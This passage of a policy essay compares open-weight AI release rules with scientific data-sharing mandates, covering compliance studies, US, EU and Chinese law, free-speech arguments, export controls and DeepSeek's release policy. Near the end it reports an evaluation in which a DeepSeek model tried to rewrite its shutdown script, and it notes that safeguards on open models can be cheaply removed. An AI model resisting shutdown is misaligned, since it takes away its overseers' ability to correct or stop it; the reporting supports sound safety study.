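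Future models may also need less data. The BDL levels assume that functional data matter most, but the authors acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to redraw the levels. Tu found no sign that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.2 models had learned from protein sequences at scale. Yet in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to five targets. Designing a binding protein is much easier than designing a virus, but the result suggests that reasoning can partly make up for missing data.

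A regulator judging a filtered model should therefore ask which abilities an outsider could restore. If someone could restore an ability for $80 using public data, the regulator should treat the model as if it already had that ability. The developer should get credit only for leaving out material that is hard to obtain, and should have to show who holds that material and how they protect it.

An assessment of a filtered model can become outdated after the weights are released. Someone who downloads the model today can keep it and retrain it once the missing data leak or become cheap to produce.

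## Checking compliance and enforcing the rule

Many journals have required authors to deposit sequences for more than thirty years, so other scientists have had time to check whether they comply. Most do, but the share who don't ranges from a few percent to nearly half, depending on the field and on how hard the journal tries to enforce the rule.

### Sequences that never arrived

In *Data Sharing*, Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter (2006) examined recent papers from six journals that required authors to submit DNA sequences to GenBank. They searched the database for each study's sequences, as any reader would. Depending on the journal, 3% to 20% of the papers gave no accession number, and 3% to 15% of the studies had never deposited their sequences.

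The three biologists knew of authors who had held sequences back on purpose, but they suspected many others had forgotten to deposit them. Nobody at the journals was well placed to remind them. Reviewers judged the science and didn't think checking the deposit was their job, while office staff often lacked the training to notice a missing accession number.

The record is worse in metagenomics, which sequences all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or gut contents. Eckert, Di Cesare and colleagues (2020), in *Every fifth published metagenome is not available to science*, examined 1,269 papers and found no public data for 20.6% of them. Most of these papers gave no location for the data, but 7.7% of all 1,269 gave an accession number that didn't exist or led to an empty record. The problem looked like an honest mistake, such as a typing error, in only eight papers.

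The share of missing data rose from 17% in 2016 to 21% in 2018. Eckert and colleagues suspect this was because metagenomics was spreading to technological and applied journals, where 43% of papers had no accessible data, against 13% in biology journals. Compliance also differed between *Nature* and *Scientific Reports*, which share a publisher and a data policy. Every metagenome paper in *Nature* complied, while data were missing for more than 35% of those in *Scientific Reports*.

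Estimates of noncompliance also depend on which journals are sampled and what counts as sharing. *The archives are half-empty* (Jurburg, Konzack and colleagues, 2020) found that only 7.2% of 2,015 studies had not made their data public, but its sample came from 17 microbiology journals, where depositing data has presumably long been routine. *Tier-based standards for FAIR sequence data and metadata sharing in microbiome research* (Kim, Lavrinienko and colleagues, 2025) found that 45.2% of 2,929 papers on human gut microbes, from a much wider range of journals, failed a stricter test that required both an accession number and downloadable raw sequences.

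### Firm rules and polite ones

The best comparison of journal rules comes from population genetics. Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, looked for the data behind 229 papers in 12 journals. All the papers used the same program, so the data were similar and about equally easy to post. Four journals had no rule on archiving data, four recommended it, and four required it. Two of the journals that required it also made authors state in the paper where the data were.

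The results are in odds, which are easy to misread. If 5% of papers have their data online, the odds are 5 to 95. The last column below shows what each rule would achieve from that illustrative starting point.

| Journal's rule | Odds of finding the data, compared with no rule | Share online, if it were 5% with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends archiving | 3.6 times | 16% |
| Requires archiving | 17 times | 47% |
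| Requires archiving and a statement of where the data are | 974 times | 98% |

The effect of a recommendation was too small to distinguish from chance. The 974 figure comes from just two journals and is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range, about 98 times, would bring the share to 84%.

More willing authors probably don't explain the strict journals' higher archiving rates. At the three journals where Vines and colleagues could check, none of the 27 eligible papers from 2010, the year before the rule, had archived its data. A long policy didn't help either. *PLoS One* had a policy of more than 1,000 words that stopped short of a plain requirement, and 11% of its papers had data online.

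*How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* found much the same pattern. A mandatory policy raised the odds of sharing 9.5 times, while encouragement had almost no effect. But only 14 of the 29 papers under a blanket mandate had shared their data. The extra benefit of a data statement also became statistically insignificant after adjusting for the journal's policy, so the statement may matter less than the table suggests.

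Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025) obtained submission records from two journals for *From policy to practice*. *Ecology Letters* began requiring a link to data and code with every manuscript in 2023, and 42.6% of first submissions that autumn had one. *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* returns incomplete manuscripts, and 96.5% of its research submissions involving data included the data or code. That figure excludes the manuscripts the journal had sent back, so it overstates authors' willingness to share, but it fairly measures what the check achieves. Of the 275 journals that Ivimey-Cook and colleagues surveyed, only 38.2% required data sharing.

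### "Available on request"

Many journals have let authors promise to share their data instead of depositing it, usually with a line in the paper telling readers to ask them for it. Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, tested this on 875 papers from *Nature* and *Science*. When they couldn't find the most important data, they wrote to the authors. They obtained the data in 42.3% of cases where the paper had promised data on request, and in 38.3% of cases where it had promised nothing. The difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the promise made the data easier to get.

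Other attempts to obtain data have gone worse. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data. Only 6.9% sent anything usable. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors whose journals required them to share. Four refused, and still refused when reminded of the rule. Vines and colleagues received 59% of the data sets they requested, an unusually high share, though their reminders upset some authors.

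A promise to share data on request is hard to enforce because nobody can test it until a reader asks for the data, and by then the journal has published the paper and lost its leverage. The data also become harder to get as authors change jobs and lose files. Tedersoo and colleagues estimated that availability on request fell by 5.9% for each year since publication, compared with 3.5% for data that were already public.

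An editor can check an accession number before publication, while the author still needs the journal's approval. A computer can do much of this work by testing whether the number leads to a record. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that looks up the accession numbers in papers, and it separated papers that met the minimum standard from those that didn't with 97.2% accuracy.

A valid record number proves only that the record exists. Researchers complain in *Give credit where credit is due, also for omics data* that the record is often still set to private. The data may also be incomplete or hard to reuse. Roche, Kruuk and colleagues (2015), in *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution*, examined 100 data sets from journals with strong mandates and found 56% incomplete. They judged that 64% were archived in a way that partly or entirely prevented reuse.

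Model weights have an advantage here because an inspector can run them. *Responsible, practical genomic data sharing that accelerates research* (Byrd, Greene and colleagues, 2020) describes Kipoi, a repository of genomics models that automatically tests whether each one works. A testing institute could do the same with a deposited frontier model, then compare its answers with those of the product on sale. It could also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The hash could reasonably serve as the model's accession number, although it wouldn't prove that the developer had deposited its best model.

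### What researchers gave as reasons

The Human Genome Project's scientists agreed to share early and mostly did. David Haussler, who helped assemble the genome, recalls in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) that successful researchers had previously held onto their data for as long as they could. According to Powell, the field has since partly returned to that practice, and scientists are struggling to keep information free in repositories that hold genetic readouts from tens of millions of people.

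Some reasons for withholding data are legitimate. Of the authors who refused to share data with Tedersoo and colleagues, 23.1% gave legal or privacy reasons, 29.2% said they had no time to look for the data, and 27.7% said they had lost it. In a worldwide survey, *Data sharing, management, use, and reuse*, scientists whose data weren't fully available most often mentioned the need to publish first, along with lack of time, rights and funding.

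Rivalry comes up in the survey but hardly at all in the replies to actual requests, perhaps because "I haven't had time" is easier to write to a colleague than "I'm not finished with it". Tedersoo and colleagues point out that a team can get dozens of papers out of one large DNA data set. AI developers have more in common with such a team than with the genome centres, whose job was to produce data for other people.

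### When the rule forbids release

All these studies concern people who were supposed to disclose something and didn't. Most proposed rules on releasing AI models would instead stop or delay a developer who wants to publish. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes the current American argument as being more about who may build, copy and distribute a model than about what AI can do.

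A rule against releasing dangerous models needs more reliable enforcement than a rule requiring data sharing, because a release can't be undone. If 3% to 15% of authors fail to deposit a sequence, GenBank still gets the other 85% to 97%, and the missing sequences can be added later. If a rule holding back ten dangerous models failed equally often, the chance that at least one would get out is about 26% with a 3% failure rate for each model, and about 80% with a 15% rate.

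Sanctions after the event are less useful when the violation is releasing model weights. Noor and colleagues proposed giving authors a month's notice and then taking the paper off the journal's website until the sequences appeared. That would work reasonably well on an author who wants readers, but taking down a file of weights does nothing about the copies. The compliance studies apply most directly to a rule that makes developers deposit a model with a testing institute, because that rule, like a data-sharing mandate, requires them to hand something over.

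### Who could refuse an AI developer

Journals and conferences can refuse a paper about a model, and they could ask for a link to the weights as routinely as biology editors ask for an accession number. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, already has authors complete a checklist that asks about code and data, but it lets them answer no. A stricter rule would help secure the release of models from academics and from companies that want scientific credit, but not of most frontier models.

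Funders have more leverage when they pay for the training or lend the computers, but only if they check compliance. All of Us, an American research programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, requires scientists who use its data to deposit their papers in a free public archive. About a third of the 72 papers examined in *The All of Us dataset in scientific research* seem to be missing from the archive. The programme also tells authors that it doesn't currently enforce its ban on embargoes. A funder of AI models could withhold the final payment until the developer supplied a deposit number.

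Hosting platforms are the closest thing to an editor for open-weight models. Hugging Face could refuse to list a very capable model without a certificate number from a testing institute, and could check the number automatically. But the developer could release the model elsewhere. In December 2023, the French company Mistral released a model by posting a link to a file-sharing network. Platforms also can't make anyone publish, so they can help enforce only rules that restrict release.

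**Governments** can bind developers who don't need any of the other enforcers, but a law still needs someone to enforce it. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* says that many sponsors ignored a 2007 American law requiring them to report the results of registered clinical trials, and that federal officials did little about it.

### What the new laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must also publish frameworks, but they will have only 72 hours to report incidents and will face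 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and starts at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, just as an editor can check whether a paper has a data statement, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company follows it. Until the audits begin, the public depends largely on regulators and whistleblowers to find out.

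None of these duties determines whether or when a developer may publish its weights. A company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model if its own framework allowed it.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence from some of its technical documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

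The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing weights, but the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That gives the Commission real power over hosted access but little over weights that people have already downloaded.

President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting framework a "de facto" licensing system, and wrote in October that the administration still hadn't published it. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, whereas authors could read the crystallographers' one-page policy of 1989, despite its faults.

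In July, Masnick wrote on the news site Techdirt that the administration had also considered limiting open-weight models, an idea he opposes. Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits. Google and OpenAI signed it a few days late, and Anthropic had not signed. Nvidia's position resembles Merck's on gene fragments, because Nvidia sells the chips and gains when more people have models to run on them.

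### Is publishing weights free speech?

A journal can refuse a paper without restricting anyone's constitutional rights, because the author can publish elsewhere, but a government that forbids publication may be restricting them. The First Amendment limits how American governments can regulate speech, and lawyers disagree about whether model weights count as speech.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the program text that people write, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment probably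 protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The opposing argument is that a language model is made from human expression and produces more of it. An article in Lawfare calls such models a form of "pure speech", though it describes the point as contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction only if the government has a compelling reason for it and restricts no more than necessary. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails.

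Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle isn't a message from one human to another, but that a law on weights could still be unconstitutional in some cases. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger, because nobody learns anything by looking at a trillion numbers. People run weights rather than read them, so weights are more like a machine part than an essay.

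But a drafter shouldn't rely on winning that argument. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

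Those protections might resemble the ones the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and had to prove the case there. A release rule for AI could likewise set a short deadline for the regulator and provide a prompt hearing before a judge. It would also be safer to restrict models for what tests show they can do, such as breaking into networks, than for the opinions they express.

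If a law forced companies to publish their model weights, the government might have to compensate them, because the Supreme Court treated a company's trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Requiring companies to deposit the weights confidentially would be easier to defend.

### Export controls, before and after publication

Export controls can be very powerful while a developer still holds the weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

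That enforcement was quick but clumsy, because it cut off Americans whom the directive didn't cover. Before restricting some users, a regulator should make sure the developer can identify them.

Very little of this power remains after publication. The exemption for published information, which complicated the H5N1 plan, also covers open weights. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that lawyers and policy analysts have been discussing this gap since January 2025 without finding a workable way to close it. Even without the exemption, a licence requirement could hardly stop someone abroad from copying a file that is already on servers there. American controls also don't let the US government block weights that a Chinese company trains and publishes.

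Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Equipment for making advanced chips is one candidate, and an article in Just Security accepts that controls on it still impose real costs and delays. But these controls affect only models that developers have yet to train.

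## How model weights differ from deposited data

A government with the power to delay or require a release still has to decide when to use that power. The history of the data archives can inform that decision only where model weights resemble data.

In *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2024), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group wrote that open data, code and infrastructure had been critical to science, and that this openness had always left room for controls where safety required them. The group wanted a similar approach to open-weight models, and recommended "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk, together with a general bias towards openness.

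### The July 2026 dispute

The argument became much more heated after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model.

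On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They warn that relying on closed models leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They say "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" because attackers will use advanced AI. They also expect outside scrutiny to make models safer, because many people can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, as they do with open-source software.

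The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of what they publish and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose premature restrictions and would prefer that the government help startups and researchers get computing power. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), says a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

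Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, writing that the company had never advocated a ban and calling open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

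Amodei mainly worries that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. Amodei also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and thinks open weights may be riskier in this case because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

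Masnick (2026) was not persuaded, adding in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

Both sides have commercial interests in how open models are regulated. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to closed models, so rules that burden open ones could spare them competition. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned of this kind of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, and many other signatories of the letter build products on weights they get for free. Google and OpenAI could sign without giving anything up, because the letter asks governments to let developers publish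 weights but doesn't ask any developer to publish them.

### A proposal for tiers

*Beyond the Binary* sets out a more detailed plan for staged release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote the paper in July 2025 and reposted it in February 2026.

Tiered access rules would let developers open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, on terms borrowed from dbGaP and UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that doesn't expose the weights. The researchers who propose these rules accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

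One argument for a common standard is that companies now decide separately and inconsistently whether to release model weights. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but outsiders had no common standard for checking.

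The plan would require AI developers to justify releasing weights, whereas the archives require biologists to justify withholding data. Taken literally, this would be very strict, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Özcan and colleagues suggest a more workable standard, the "safety case" used by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a developer makes precise claims and supports them with evidence and argument. Whether even that is too strict depends on how much weights differ from data.

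### What a copy lets an unskilled person do

A model can carry out a task for someone who couldn't do it alone, whereas someone who downloads a protein structure needs training to learn anything from it. Even a dangerous sequence is only a starting point, and using it takes expertise. Eckard Wimmer's laboratory, which built poliovirus from a published sequence, was staffed by virologists.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives a recent example in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The use of this tool doesn't prove that an amateur could have carried out the attacks, since a skilled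 attacker might also choose it to save time.

The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which narrows the contrast between model weights and deposited data. But people can rent this hardware, and they don't need to understand how the model works.

An unskilled user can also do more good with a model than with a database. A clinic with no programmers would get little from GenBank, but it could use a model to draft letters and summarise records. The case for release is therefore stronger than it was for data if the model is harmless, and weaker if the model is good at attacks. This supports Amodei's view that regulators should judge models by their dangerous abilities, whether or not the weights are open.

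### Uses that nobody has listed

A PDB entry describes one molecule or a small group of them, so a referee can guess most of what readers will do with it. A general model has far more uses, and users can add others. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that people can fine-tune weights for almost any application.

But the archives also had surprising uses. The crystallographers who petitioned for compulsory deposition could hardly have planned for AlphaFold, which may be the policy's best result. A rule requiring depositors to list uses in advance might have prevented AlphaFold.

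AlphaFold is a real argument for open weights, but it took decades of accumulated data, a lot of computing power and an expert team, so people had plenty of time to see it coming. By contrast, thousands of people can try new uses of an open-weight model on the day it is released.

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group distinguishes "identified" risks, such as known kinds of cyberattack, from "emergent" ones, which come from abilities nobody predicted. Testers can look for identified risks, but they will find emergent ones mainly by luck or by letting more people use the model.

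The group also warns against relying on the amount of computing used in training as a measure of danger. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2 needed much less computing to train than many language models, but still carried risks that deserved attention. The group recommends that anyone setting a threshold separately specify the concern, the measurement, the value that triggers action, and the action. For hacking, the concern might be that a model can take over a company's network. The measurement could be the share of simulated attacks it completes, the trigger could be one in ten, and the action could be a delay in publishing the weights.

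The possibility of unlisted uses is a reason to release a model in stages, because the developer can still respond to an unexpected harmful use while the model is on its own servers. Staging helps less if the early stages include only a few testers, who will miss much of what a million users would find.

### What the owner gives up

Biologists kept the credit for the structures they deposited, but a company that publishes its weights may be giving away its main product.

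But some developers lose much less than others by releasing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that publishing weights brings Chinese startups attention while they look for investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models, so it helps if customers can run the current ones themselves.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some of their newer licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can therefore publish its weights and still charge its biggest users, which the PDB's rule that data are free for any use would not allow.

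This difference favours letting developers decide whether to release a model instead of compelling them to. It has no bearing on whether the model is safe to publish, since a company may have a good commercial reason to publish a dangerous one.

### What outsiders can check

Deposited data are useful partly because they show how an author reached a conclusion. Weights show the result of training but not how the developer produced it. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that developers of open-weight models rarely also publish the training data and code. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without those.

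With the weights, an outsider can rerun the developer's tests, try new ones and study what happens inside the model, but can't reliably work out whether the test questions were in the training data. Kratsios's accusation raised a similar problem. Kimi K3's weights are public, but an investigator trying to find out how far Moonshot had relied on Anthropic's models would also want Moonshot's training records.

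Weights alone are rather like atomic coordinates without structure factors, which were useful but left readers to take a good deal on trust.

The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. Users can remove a flaw in open-source software by installing the maintainers' fixed version, but if a model is found to help with attacks, an attacker will keep the old version even after the developer publishes a safer one. Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

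The signatories are still right that outsiders can learn more from weights than from a website. But a developer could give the weights privately to several independent laboratories, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If the aim is scrutiny, those laboratories should get the training records too. The developer would then disclose more than most open-weight developers do now, but to far fewer people.

### Copies that nobody can recall

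Nobody can recall published weights, just as the Protein Data Bank could not recall the fraudulent structure 2HR0. A developer also has few ways to control what people do with their copies of the weights.

Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited it. Built-in safeguards aren't much better. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove those on a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something else.

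The committee compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model would be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because users can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Readers can use an accession number to trace a sequence as long as authors keep citing it, but a company that renames a model may have no reason to mention the original.

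The permanence of released weights also protects honest users. When Anthropic switched off two hosted models in June to comply with the export directive, a company using a downloaded open-weight model could have kept working. This makes the signatories' warning about "single points of failure" look quite reasonable.

A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth the inconvenience, assuming that the developer won't publish if tests find a serious hazard. The delay pays if:

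p × d × m × H > B

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious hazard, and d is the chance that testers find it during the delay. H is the harm the hazard would do, and m is the share of H that wouldn't happen anyway through other models. B is what users lose by waiting.

Suppose p is 2%, d is 50% and m is 20%. Their product is 0.002, so the delay is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 500 times what users lose. With a protein structure, the harm is usually some wasted work, so a delay for safety would almost never be worthwhile. With a model that could help someone start a pandemic, it easily could be. Ordinary hacking tools are somewhere in between.

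People who favour open release often argue that a new model adds almost no risk because similar models are already available. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group recommends looking at "marginal risk", the risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. That is sensible for a single release, but if every developer uses the argument, each can point to the previous release and nobody ever has to stop. A regulator should therefore also ask what would happen if all developers followed the same rule.

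Irreversibility favours staged release for models that might be dangerous. For the rest, it is mostly an advantage, as it was for data.

### Defence and concentrated power

The archives give very little guidance on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Scientists faced the same question in the H5N1 dispute and didn't have the numbers to answer it.

The letter's argument about defence seems stronger for hacking than for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, was a very large undertaking. A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in an afternoon, although it takes much longer for everyone to install the fix.

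Even for hacking, defenders don't have long to prepare. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may have had a commercial interest in saying so, but NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

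Defenders don't always need public weights. Many could get the developer's approval to use hosted models with fewer restrictions. The letter's argument is most persuasive for defenders who can't send sensitive files to another company's servers, or who live in a country that might lose access to hosted models.

The biologists' experience offers a limited precedent for using open weights to counter concentrated power. Open weights could help small companies compete with large ones, much as daily data release reassured small laboratories about the large genome centres. But the AI Policy and Governance Working Group cautions that access to weights is only part of the problem, because a few companies also have most of the computing power, data and expertise.

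Both sides of the July dispute fear concentrated power, but the signatories worry about a few AI companies, while Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments. Publishing weights helps limit the companies' power, but it doesn't stop a government from training a more powerful model in secret, which no data-sharing rule was designed to prevent.

### Washington and Chinese models

For much of 2026, the US government considered restrictions on Chinese models but held back. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts American firms' dealings with the foreign companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

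President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary testing process in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government restricted exports of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department had lifted the restriction by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). This was the most drastic American restriction of the summer, and it applied to a closed American product, the kind the government could most easily control.

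By mid-October there was still no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives.

In November officials discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, and calls the approach "name and shame". Such a disclosure resembles a data-availability statement in a paper, except that authors usually gain credit by being cited, while the disclosure would be expected to embarrass Airbnb. A company that buys software may also not know which model it contains.

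The House Homeland Security Committee's report, published on 20 November, is the most critical official account. During a seven-month investigation, the two committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track.

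The committees also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. So even severe critics of Chinese models want American developers to publish good weights, and much of the debate in Washington is about whose open models people should use. Scientific data-sharing precedents don't help answer that question, because a protein structure is equally useful whichever country it comes from.

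### Beijing's mixture of openness and control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster argues from this that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster therefore disagrees with observers who took Xi's call for openness as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risks.

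The Chinese government has good reasons to like open weights. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, adds that they hedge against American chip controls and help spread Chinese technical standards. The House Homeland Security Committee suspects China of planning to create dependence, and quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

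But according to CNAS (2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, and one option was to bar public release. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a crackdown, since the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely. A serious cyber threat to China itself seems more likely to prompt one.

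On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover installing restricted models abroad but exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry said it would ban exports of technology that uses AI to create malicious code, and require licences for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

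The draft reasonably treats hosted access as safer than handing over a model. More surprisingly, publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, granted more or less on application. Such quick approval would leave no time for testing, though it would tell the government what a company was about to publish. The automatic licence suggests that the Chinese government still sees most open releases as an advantage.

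That could change, which would affect people far outside China. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters already have to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules. Users could keep any weights they had downloaded, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a stricter licence could cut off most of the supply of better models. GenBank never depended on one government in this way, because laboratories all over the world sent it sequences.

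## Writing a release rule: a worked example

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on releasing model weights. The policy is a good practice example because DeepSeek had to make most of the choices anyone drafting a public rule faces. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the document was gone from the company's website by the next day. Users had saved copies, but it isn't clear whether DeepSeek still stands by the policy.

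### What DeepSeek wrote

DeepSeek first commits to open weights. It then requires separate approvals for hosted access and open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model approved for the website isn't automatically approved for download. DeepSeek can put safeguards on its own servers, but they don't come with the weights. It therefore has to test the model without them before an open-weight release.

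In a recent evaluation, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the server's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Anyone who tested only the hosted version would have badly underestimated how often the model does this without them.

The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
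- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help with making, obtaining or using weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation**, such as deceiving large numbers of people or swaying important decision-makers.
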